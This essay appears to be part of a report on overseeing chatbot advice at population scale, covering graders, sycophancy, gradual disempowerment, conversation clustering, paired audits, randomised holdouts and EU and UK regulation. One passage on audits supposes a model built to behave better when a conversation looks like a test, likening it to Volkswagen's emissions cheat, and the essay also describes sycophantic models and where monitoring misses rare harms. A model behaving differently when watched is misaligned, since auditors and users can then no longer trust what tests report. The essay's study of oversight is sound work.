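To measure this problem, the researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and finance questions that anyone might ask. An AI grader scored each answer for a generic user, then again using a profile of a particular user, written by someone with experience in healthcare or financial advice. The answers averaged about 5 out of 7 ("safe") for the generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For the least vulnerable users, they scored slightly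 higher than for the generic user. When the researchers added five personal details to the questions, the new answers scored almost 4 for highly vulnerable users, still about a point below the generic score.

Nobody has checked this grader against human experts, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. A company can keep per-interaction tests and partly fix the problem by giving its grader user profiles. But it can't test every kind of user. Each profile in the study had 14 details, and even with only three possible values per detail, there would be about 4.8 million profiles to test for each question. Kempermann and colleagues suggest concentrating on highly vulnerable people with high-stakes questions.

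### Alignment myopia

Even a grader who knows the user well sees only the conversation, and so may miss harm that comes later. In AI research, *alignment* usually means making an AI system behave as people intend. Denton and colleagues use *alignment myopia* to mean aligning AI with people's immediate preferences while paying too little attention to long-term consequences.

They argue that companies treat what users like in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them later, and that the two can differ. A student may highly rate a chatbot that writes her essay, though she would have learned more by working through it herself. If millions of people make the same choice, it could affect others too. For instance, people who get their answers from AI may contribute less to the shared sources that others learn from.

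Platforms that use recommender systems found that clicks were a poor guide to users' longer-term interests, so they began to optimise for "long-term value". But most measured that value by whether people kept coming back, which can also reward addiction. Looking further ahead doesn't help much if the company still measures the wrong thing.

Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations with Claude highly, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not clearly favour such answers. The evidence of lasting harm is even weaker, because the longest chatbot trials ran for only four weeks.

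Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour because so much else affects users' lives. They also raise the problem of paternalism, since a company that overrides what users want today for the sake of their future welfare has to decide what that welfare is. Their argument is a good reason to find out what happens to users later, but it doesn't show that the outcomes will be bad.

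### When good answers add up to a bad result

Advice that helps one person can fail when many people follow it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a patient that her clinic's phone line is quietest at two o'clock. If it tells thousands of patients the same thing, and many of them call then, the line will jam. A grader who checked each answer against the clinic's past call records would have marked every one correct.

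*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the much broader claim that alignment "does not compose", meaning that well-behaved AI systems can form a badly behaved group. In one experiment Großmann cites, Shen and colleagues compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, using models that had learned to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Some of the groups' bad behaviour may therefore have come from faults that better tests of single agents would have found.

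Großmann also argues that very rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when people use a system millions of times. The arithmetic is correct, as the estimate of 260 million potentially harmful replies a year showed, but good answers add up at the same rate. If a chatbot does more good than harm for a thousand users, using it a million times as much doesn't worsen that balance unless harm grows faster than use, as it does when everyone rings the clinic at once. Großmann suggests this could happen if one failure spreads as AI systems copy themselves, or if competition favours systems that behave worse. Both are more plausible for autonomous agents than for a chatbot that answers questions about pensions.

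The paper also cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can guarantee that a complex AI system will behave well on every possible input. Doctors also practise without such a guarantee, so the lack of one doesn't show that testing is inadequate.

Fixing a fault in single answers can create a problem for society. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes an AI that reliably does what its developers want from one that avoids worsening harmful trends in society. A recommender system that gets people to click more may succeed by the developers' standard while making users addicted. The paper applies the same distinction to sycophancy. A company might reduce sycophancy by training its model to push back when users are wrong, but this also gives the company more power to override what users believe.

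A sycophantic chatbot may leave average opinion unchanged, but one that doesn't adapt its answers to users' opinions pushes everyone towards the same view. That is an improvement if the view is correct, but if it is biased, people's errors may no longer cancel out.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system suddenly turning against them. They argue that economies and states now serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP.

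If AI does most of that work, people lose income and therefore influence as consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that the result could be as bad as human extinction.

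If the earlier steps are right, the conclusion about individual systems follows. When an AI does a clerk's job exactly as the employer wants, a test of its work will find no fault, even though the clerk has lost her income. The earlier steps are more doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to resist together. That may happen, but it is a further prediction. Competition doesn't have to eliminate human oversight either, since a regulator can require every firm in a market to keep it.

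The gradual disempowerment argument is also more about work than advice. A man who asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy still has his wages and still chooses what to spend them on. Biased advice could make his purchases reflect his wishes less well, and delegation could do so even more. But an average ChatGPT user probably changes only five to eight decisions a year because of its advice, and some of those changes give people more control, such as when they learn how to challenge a bill. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to watch how much people delegate, but only a weak objection to how companies test advice today.

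### What per-interaction standards can do at scale

When many people use the same model, a correction can reach as many of them as a mistake does. If a thousand pension advisers all favoured expensive funds, all thousand would need retraining, but a company that finds the same bias in its model can correct every later answer with one update. In the first section's invented example, that update would spare savers the £12.5 million a year they lost to biased advice. Large corrections appear possible, since Anthropic's newer model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the one before.

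But a company can fix only the biases it finds, and retraining doesn't move anyone out of a fund they have already chosen. Retraining can also introduce new faults. OpenAI acknowledges that training sometimes accidentally teaches a model to act against the Spec, and that some unusual situations "only show up at scale".

A rule for single answers can also be designed to change the combined effect of many answers. A government that wants fewer strokes might limit the salt in each loaf of bread. Inspectors would test individual loaves, even though no single loaf causes a stroke. Similarly, a company could require its chatbot to state the yearly charge whenever it names a fund. The rule would be easy to check in each answer, and its purpose would be to reduce what millions of savers pay.

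Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard partly of this kind. Every answer would have to be accurate, honest and lawful. Companies would also judge advice by its results where they can observe them, such as whether a patient got better, rather than by whether the user liked it. They argue for lawfulness partly on the basis of total effects, citing a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. Helping one person do this may benefit him, but an AI that helps everyone do it would strengthen the system that makes connections necessary.

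Judging advice by results could reward useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that good results can't override. Their proposal is harder to apply to pension advice, where the results may take decades to appear.

The comparison with salt is also limited, because an inspector can measure the salt in a single loaf but can't detect from a single answer a shift from 50% to 51% in how often a chatbot recommends saving. A company could avoid the problem by having the chatbot set out both options without choosing between them, but people who wanted a recommendation would get less help.

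Many biases also aren't worth removing, because they do users almost no harm or are smaller than the biases in the advice people would otherwise get. With enough answers, a company could detect tiny shifts in almost any kind of recommendation, most of which would matter very little. To decide whether to act, it has to know how much a bias harms people and what they would have done without the chatbot. Neither fact appears in the answer, which is another reason not to rely only on tests of single answers.

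Some critics expect society to handle the problems that the tests miss. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a *normal technology*, whose effects depend on people and institutions. On this view, courts, regulators and competitors can deal with many of the effects, as they have with earlier technologies. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but replies that they also change in response to AI, which can create new risks. For example, a public consultation works partly because writing hundreds of comments takes much effort, and AI removes that effort.

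The banks that have restricted AI agents show that institutions can respond quickly to a risk they notice. An office that receives 100,000 machine-written comments will notice them too. But a saver who overpays by £50 a year probably won't complain, because she doesn't know she is overpaying. So the normal-technology view is more reassuring about conspicuous failures than about small biases.

### Which failures a test of single answers can catch

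| Failure | Can a test of single answers or conversations catch it? |
|---|---|
| A false or dangerous statement | Yes, if the test includes a question that triggers it |
| Giving in when the user objects | Yes, if the grader reads the whole conversation |
| Advice that is unsafe for a vulnerable user | Only if the grader knows enough about the user |
| Salary estimates that are always 10% too high | Yes, if the grader has the true figures |
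| Recommending one of two acceptable options slightly too often | No |
| Good advice that fails when everyone follows it | Only if the grader knows how many people will get it |
| Loss of skill after months of use | No, though a rule can discourage the kinds of answer that cause it |

A grader with the right records can catch an inflated salary estimate, because the estimate is wrong every time. But a chatbot may recommend saving slightly too often without ever giving a wrong answer, and no extra information about a single conversation would expose that.

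Per-interaction tests can therefore give strong evidence that something is wrong with a model, but much weaker evidence that its overall effect on people is good.

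## How could oversight work across whole populations?

Nobody can read every AI consultation, but four ways of measuring how a model advises people in general look workable: automated analysis of conversations, audits with matched questions, randomised comparisons of models, and reporting systems like those for medicines. Randomised comparisons give the best evidence of how the advice affected people's lives. EU law will require some population-level checks of ChatGPT from January 2027, while general-purpose chatbots remain outside financial regulation in the UK.

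### Why people can't read it all

If 1.2 billion people each consulted AI 300 times a year, there would be about a billion consultations a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 16.7 million hours a day. That would require 2.1 million reviewers working eight hours every day of the year, or about 3.5 million if they had weekends and holidays off. At £15 an hour, their wages would total about £91 billion a year.

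Even then, the reviewers would miss a slight lean towards one of two acceptable options, because no single answer reveals it. Reviewing a random sample would take far less work. Four people could read 40,000 consultations in about a month, and the results would be almost as precise for a billion consultations as for a million, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. But strangers would be reading about the debts, illnesses and marriages of 40,000 people. The reviewers would also need to know what to count, and they still wouldn't learn what anyone did after the conversation.

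### Analysing conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards the small ones. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then rates how well each cluster's summary protects privacy, from 1 to 5.

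This kind of analysis can lead to corrections. When Anthropic studied how people use its models for personal guidance, it found sycophancy about relationships and trained newer models to reduce it. Clustering can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, which a test written in advance cannot do. But it can miss rare problems. Suppose one conversation in 25,000 encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A sample of a million would contain about 40 of these, so a cut-off of 50 would remove them, although there would be 40,000 of them among a billion consultations a day. A sample of ten million would contain about 400, enough to pass the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would also work, but it would make individuals easier to identify.

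Private information can also leak through the privacy protections, as *CLIOPATRA* shows. Users have to trust the company, which still holds the original conversations, and outsiders see only the results it decides to publish.

A larger gap is that transcripts record only the conversation itself. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. In its data, 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, but others may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. This would help, although people often can't say what they would have done without the guidance.

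### Asking the same question twice

Outsiders can test a model without seeing anyone's conversations. They send it two versions of a question that differ in one detail and compare the answers. Economists have long tested employers for discrimination this way, sending out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Trabelsi and colleagues did much the same with AI, swapping job titles, and found that an AI-related title raised salary estimates.

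Suppose an auditor writes 2,000 pairs of questions about pension funds. The questions in each pair differ only in whether the saver is a man or a woman. The model recommends equally risky funds in 1,800 pairs. In the other 200, the man gets the riskier fund 120 times and the woman 80 times. If sex made no difference, each would get it about 100 times, give or take 7. The men got it 20 times more than expected, which is nearly three times that margin, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Overall, the model recommends the riskier fund to men about 2 percentage points more often.

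Pairing reduces the number of answers the test needs because the two savers are identical except for their sex. If the auditor had compared unrelated men and women, half of whom got the riskier fund, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points would have taken about 9,800 answers for each sex.

The audit measures a gap but can't show whether it is unfair. Women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer, and an adviser might cite that as a reason to recommend more risk or less. Somebody has to decide which details should affect the answer. A saver's name clearly shouldn't, but it is hard to decide whether her sex should. Auditors should also change details that ought to matter. In the study by Ross and Lo, most of the models gave little weight to clients' incomes, a fault that a test changing only names would miss.

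If a model steers everyone towards expensive funds, both members of every pair get the same bad advice and the audit finds no difference. Auditors can catch this by comparing recommendations with an outside standard, such as the cheapest fund that tracks the same index. They will find it harder to imitate a user whose assistant has two years of her messages and access to her bank account. A company could also make its model behave better when an interaction looks like a test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests.

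### Comparing outcomes at random

In a *randomised holdout*, a company gives a new model to some users, keeps a random group on the old one and compares what later happens to the two groups. The Facebook election experiments worked like this. The method could also measure how a model's advice changes people's decisions.

Suppose a company has trained a new model that recommends pension funds charging an extra 0.1% a year on average. The company can discover this by comparing the new model's answers with the old one's, but the comparison doesn't show how many people switch funds because of the advice. To find out, the company asks people with pension questions to join a study and share their fund's charge six months later. If one in five agrees, it must ask 200,000 people to get 40,000 participants. It then randomly gives half of them the new model. If one in ten people switches funds because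 of the advice, the average extra charge across that half is only 0.01% a year.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Average yearly charge | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Yearly cost of a £50,000 pension | £250 | £255 |

If charges typically vary by 0.3 percentage points from person to person (the standard deviation, *s*), the uncertainty in the difference between two groups of *n* people is:

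standard error = s × √(2/n) = 0.3 × √(2/20,000) = 0.003 points

The 95% confidence interval around 0.01 points means that the new model costs each person between £2 and £8 a year. If ten million savers used it, they would pay an extra £20 million to £80 million a year in total. With only 1,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about £8 less to £18 more per person, and the company could easily conclude that the new model did no harm.

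The usual objection to trials, that companies shouldn't experiment on people, also applies to releasing a new model to everybody. Facebook faced heavy criticism in 2014 over a study that changed the emotional content of users' feeds without asking them, but a full release also exposes people to unknown effects, and the company learns less from it. In this example, the 20,000 people with the new model would pay an extra £100,000 a year between them, compared with about £50 million if the company had released it to all ten million.

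This argument justifies comparing two models that the company has good reason to think are safe, but not secretly giving people advice that the company believes is bad. Asking people for consent before assigning them a model keeps the two groups comparable, though the result may not apply to people who refuse to take part.

Some holdouts would take almost no extra effort because companies often release features gradually anyway. OpenAI gave its personal finance feature first to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Those subscribers are probably richer than the others, so comparing the two groups would show little about the feature's effect. If OpenAI had chosen early users at random, it could have learned whether the feature helped people save.

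A holdout that compares two models can't detect a bias they share. To measure that bias, the company needs a group without the AI feature. Effects that spread between people are also hard to measure. If a chatbot's advice jams a clinic's phone line, patients in the comparison group will also find it busy. Randomly assigning whole towns instead of individuals would reveal this, but a study of 50 towns gives much less precise results than one of 40,000 people. Finally, a six-month study provides little evidence about skills or habits that erode over years.

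### Learning from medicines

Trials of a new medicine usually involve too few people to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster. Doctors and patients can report a suspected reaction without proving that the medicine caused it. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days.

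Regulators then look for *signals*, meaning reactions that people report unusually often for one medicine. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a similar scheme for chatbots received 2,000 reports about one model, and 40 (2%) described someone who stopped taking a prescribed medicine on the model's advice. Suppose also that 100 of 20,000 reports about other models (0.5%) described the same thing.

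proportional reporting ratio = (40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 20,000) = 4

Analysts often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more cases, and a statistical test suggests the result isn't due to chance. Such a signal doesn't prove that the first model is at fault, because that model might attract more users with chronic illnesses, or a newspaper story might have prompted people to report.

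Relying on people to report harm works well when the harm is rare and obvious, but it is nearly useless for small biases, because people rarely notice them. The method has an advantage with AI, because the company knows roughly how many people asked about medicines and can use the number of reports to calculate a minimum rate of harm. Reports would have to record which version of the model gave the advice, since a company may replace it within months.

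Financial regulators are moving towards something similar. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the chief data officer of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in October that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) also proposes a joint plan for incidents that hit several firms at once because they rely on the same AI.

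### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, comes closest to requiring population-level oversight. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing *systemic risks* such as harm to users' physical and mental well-being, to minors and to elections. The Commission's summary doesn't mention personal finances, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, including consumer protection, so biased money advice could count as a systemic risk.

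It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT can also answer without searching the web, and it probably gives much of its personal advice that way. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission has not yet decided whether it does.

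The Act also lets approved outside researchers request internal data to study systemic risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers can get only publicly accessible data, which may not be much, since most conversations with ChatGPT are private. The right to request data also doesn't include a right to run experiments. If OpenAI never holds back a model from a random group, researchers can't request data comparing people with and without it.

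Advertising should become easier to study. OpenAI announced in the summer that it would bring ChatGPT ads to Europe, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it will have to publish a searchable collection of these ads. Auditors could then check whether ChatGPT recommends its advertisers' products more often than similar products from other companies.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble states that harm can accumulate over time, which could matter for repeated advice. But a system that accidentally favours funds with slightly higher charges uses no manipulative technique. A chatbot that hides its promotion of sponsored products, as one did in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fits the ban better, but a slightly less suitable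 e-book is unlikely to count as significant harm.

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed in August 2026. Companies with the most powerful models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which treats the manipulation of large populations as one of four main risks. This risk concerns deliberate attempts to change what people believe or do, so a company could follow the code closely and never check its model's pension advice for unintended bias.

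### What UK regulators can do

UK financial rules apply to particular activities, whatever technology a firm uses. Recommending a particular investment to someone based on their circumstances is a regulated activity. But the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* states that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, while a tool built specifically to give financial advice probably would be. Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny.

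Under the UK's "targeted support" rules, a bank can make recommendations designed for groups of similar customers, but it needs permission to give full personal advice. ChatGPT can respond to everything a saver tells it about herself without following either set of rules. Mills warns that this puts regulated firms at a disadvantage and leaves consumers without the usual protection.

Mills's main proposal here is for the FCA to review how people use general-purpose AI for their finances, what harm it could do and whether the boundary of regulation should move. The FCA could then issue new guidance, recommend changes to the government or leave the boundary where it is. Mills wanted the review done within three to six months of July 2026, which means by early January 2027 at the latest. Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the FCA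 was still considering in September whether to hold the review. In October the FCA said it was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work.

New powers look less likely. Mills suggests that the FCA eventually ask the government for more direct powers over specific activities and large digital companies. But Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out calling for new AI legislation. For now, the FCA is relying on existing rules and persuasion. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out its expectations for firms, technology companies and social media platforms that develop financial agents.

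Mills also wants the FCA to use AI tools to look for patterns across firms, map which firms depend on the same models and test how their systems behave together in a crisis. Human supervisors would still decide when to intervene. These tools would help with risks inside regulated firms but be less useful for advice that people get elsewhere. If a saver asks ChatGPT about funds and then moves her pension herself, the pension provider has a record of the transfer and OpenAI has a record of the conversation. Unless someone can link the two records, with her permission, neither organisation can tell whether the advice changed her choice.

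### What users can do

Some measures help people resist biased advice without changing the model. The FCA has asked AI companies for what Rusu called "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but set no deadline. Such disclaimers could correct misunderstandings about consumer protection. In an FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it went wrong.

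Disclaimers will probably do less about bias. In the same survey, 73% already knew that AI can be inaccurate, yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based only on its output, so at least 11% held both views. Disclosing commercial interests has a similar weakness. In Salvi's experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning barely reduced a persuasive chatbot's influence. Disclosure may do more good when it goes to auditors, who can compare thousands of recommendations.

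Asking several advisers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and rival chatbots make many of the same ones. A saver would do better to check a chatbot's suggestion against the fund's official list of charges, and someone in a family dispute could ask a relative who has heard the other side. Mills proposes another option, a public-interest AI service that would help people manage their money and have no products to sell. But if it ran on a popular commercial model, it could still share that model's biases.

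A chatbot could also prompt people to think before an important choice. When someone asks which pension fund to pick, the app could first ask which one she is leaning towards and why. Forming a view first can make it easier to notice when advice is wrong, and the app would have a record of her first choice to compare with her final one. A sycophantic model would tend to agree with her answer, so the app should withhold it from the model until the model has given its advice. These questions would soon become annoying if they came with every request for a recipe, so the app should ask them only when a choice is expensive or hard to reverse.

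### Who decides on the correction

Once someone finds a bias, someone has to decide what the model should do instead, and that decision affects everyone who uses the model. A mistaken correction can therefore do as much damage as the bias itself. Harmful changes could also be deliberate, since a government that can change what chatbots recommend about debt might be tempted to change what they tell people about its own record.

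Dividing oversight among several parties reduces this danger. Under the Digital Services Act, the company assesses the risks, independent auditors check its work and the European Commission supervises. Researchers with access to data can challenge all three. Companies could also publish each deliberate change to a model's advice, with the reason and the measured effect, and test large changes on a small group first.

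Corrections are easiest to justify when there is an agreed standard. Nobody needs to settle a moral question to fix salary estimates that are 10% too high, or to stop a chatbot from recommending the more expensive of two identical funds. There is no such standard for whether to leave a job or how much risk to take with savings, so a regulator that set a target would be imposing its own values. The regulator could still require that answers not depend on irrelevant details or on who is paying.

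A company can sometimes remove an AI's bias toward one answer without deciding which answer is right. If ChatGPT always discusses adopting a dog first and buying one from a breeder second, OpenAI could have it randomize the order.
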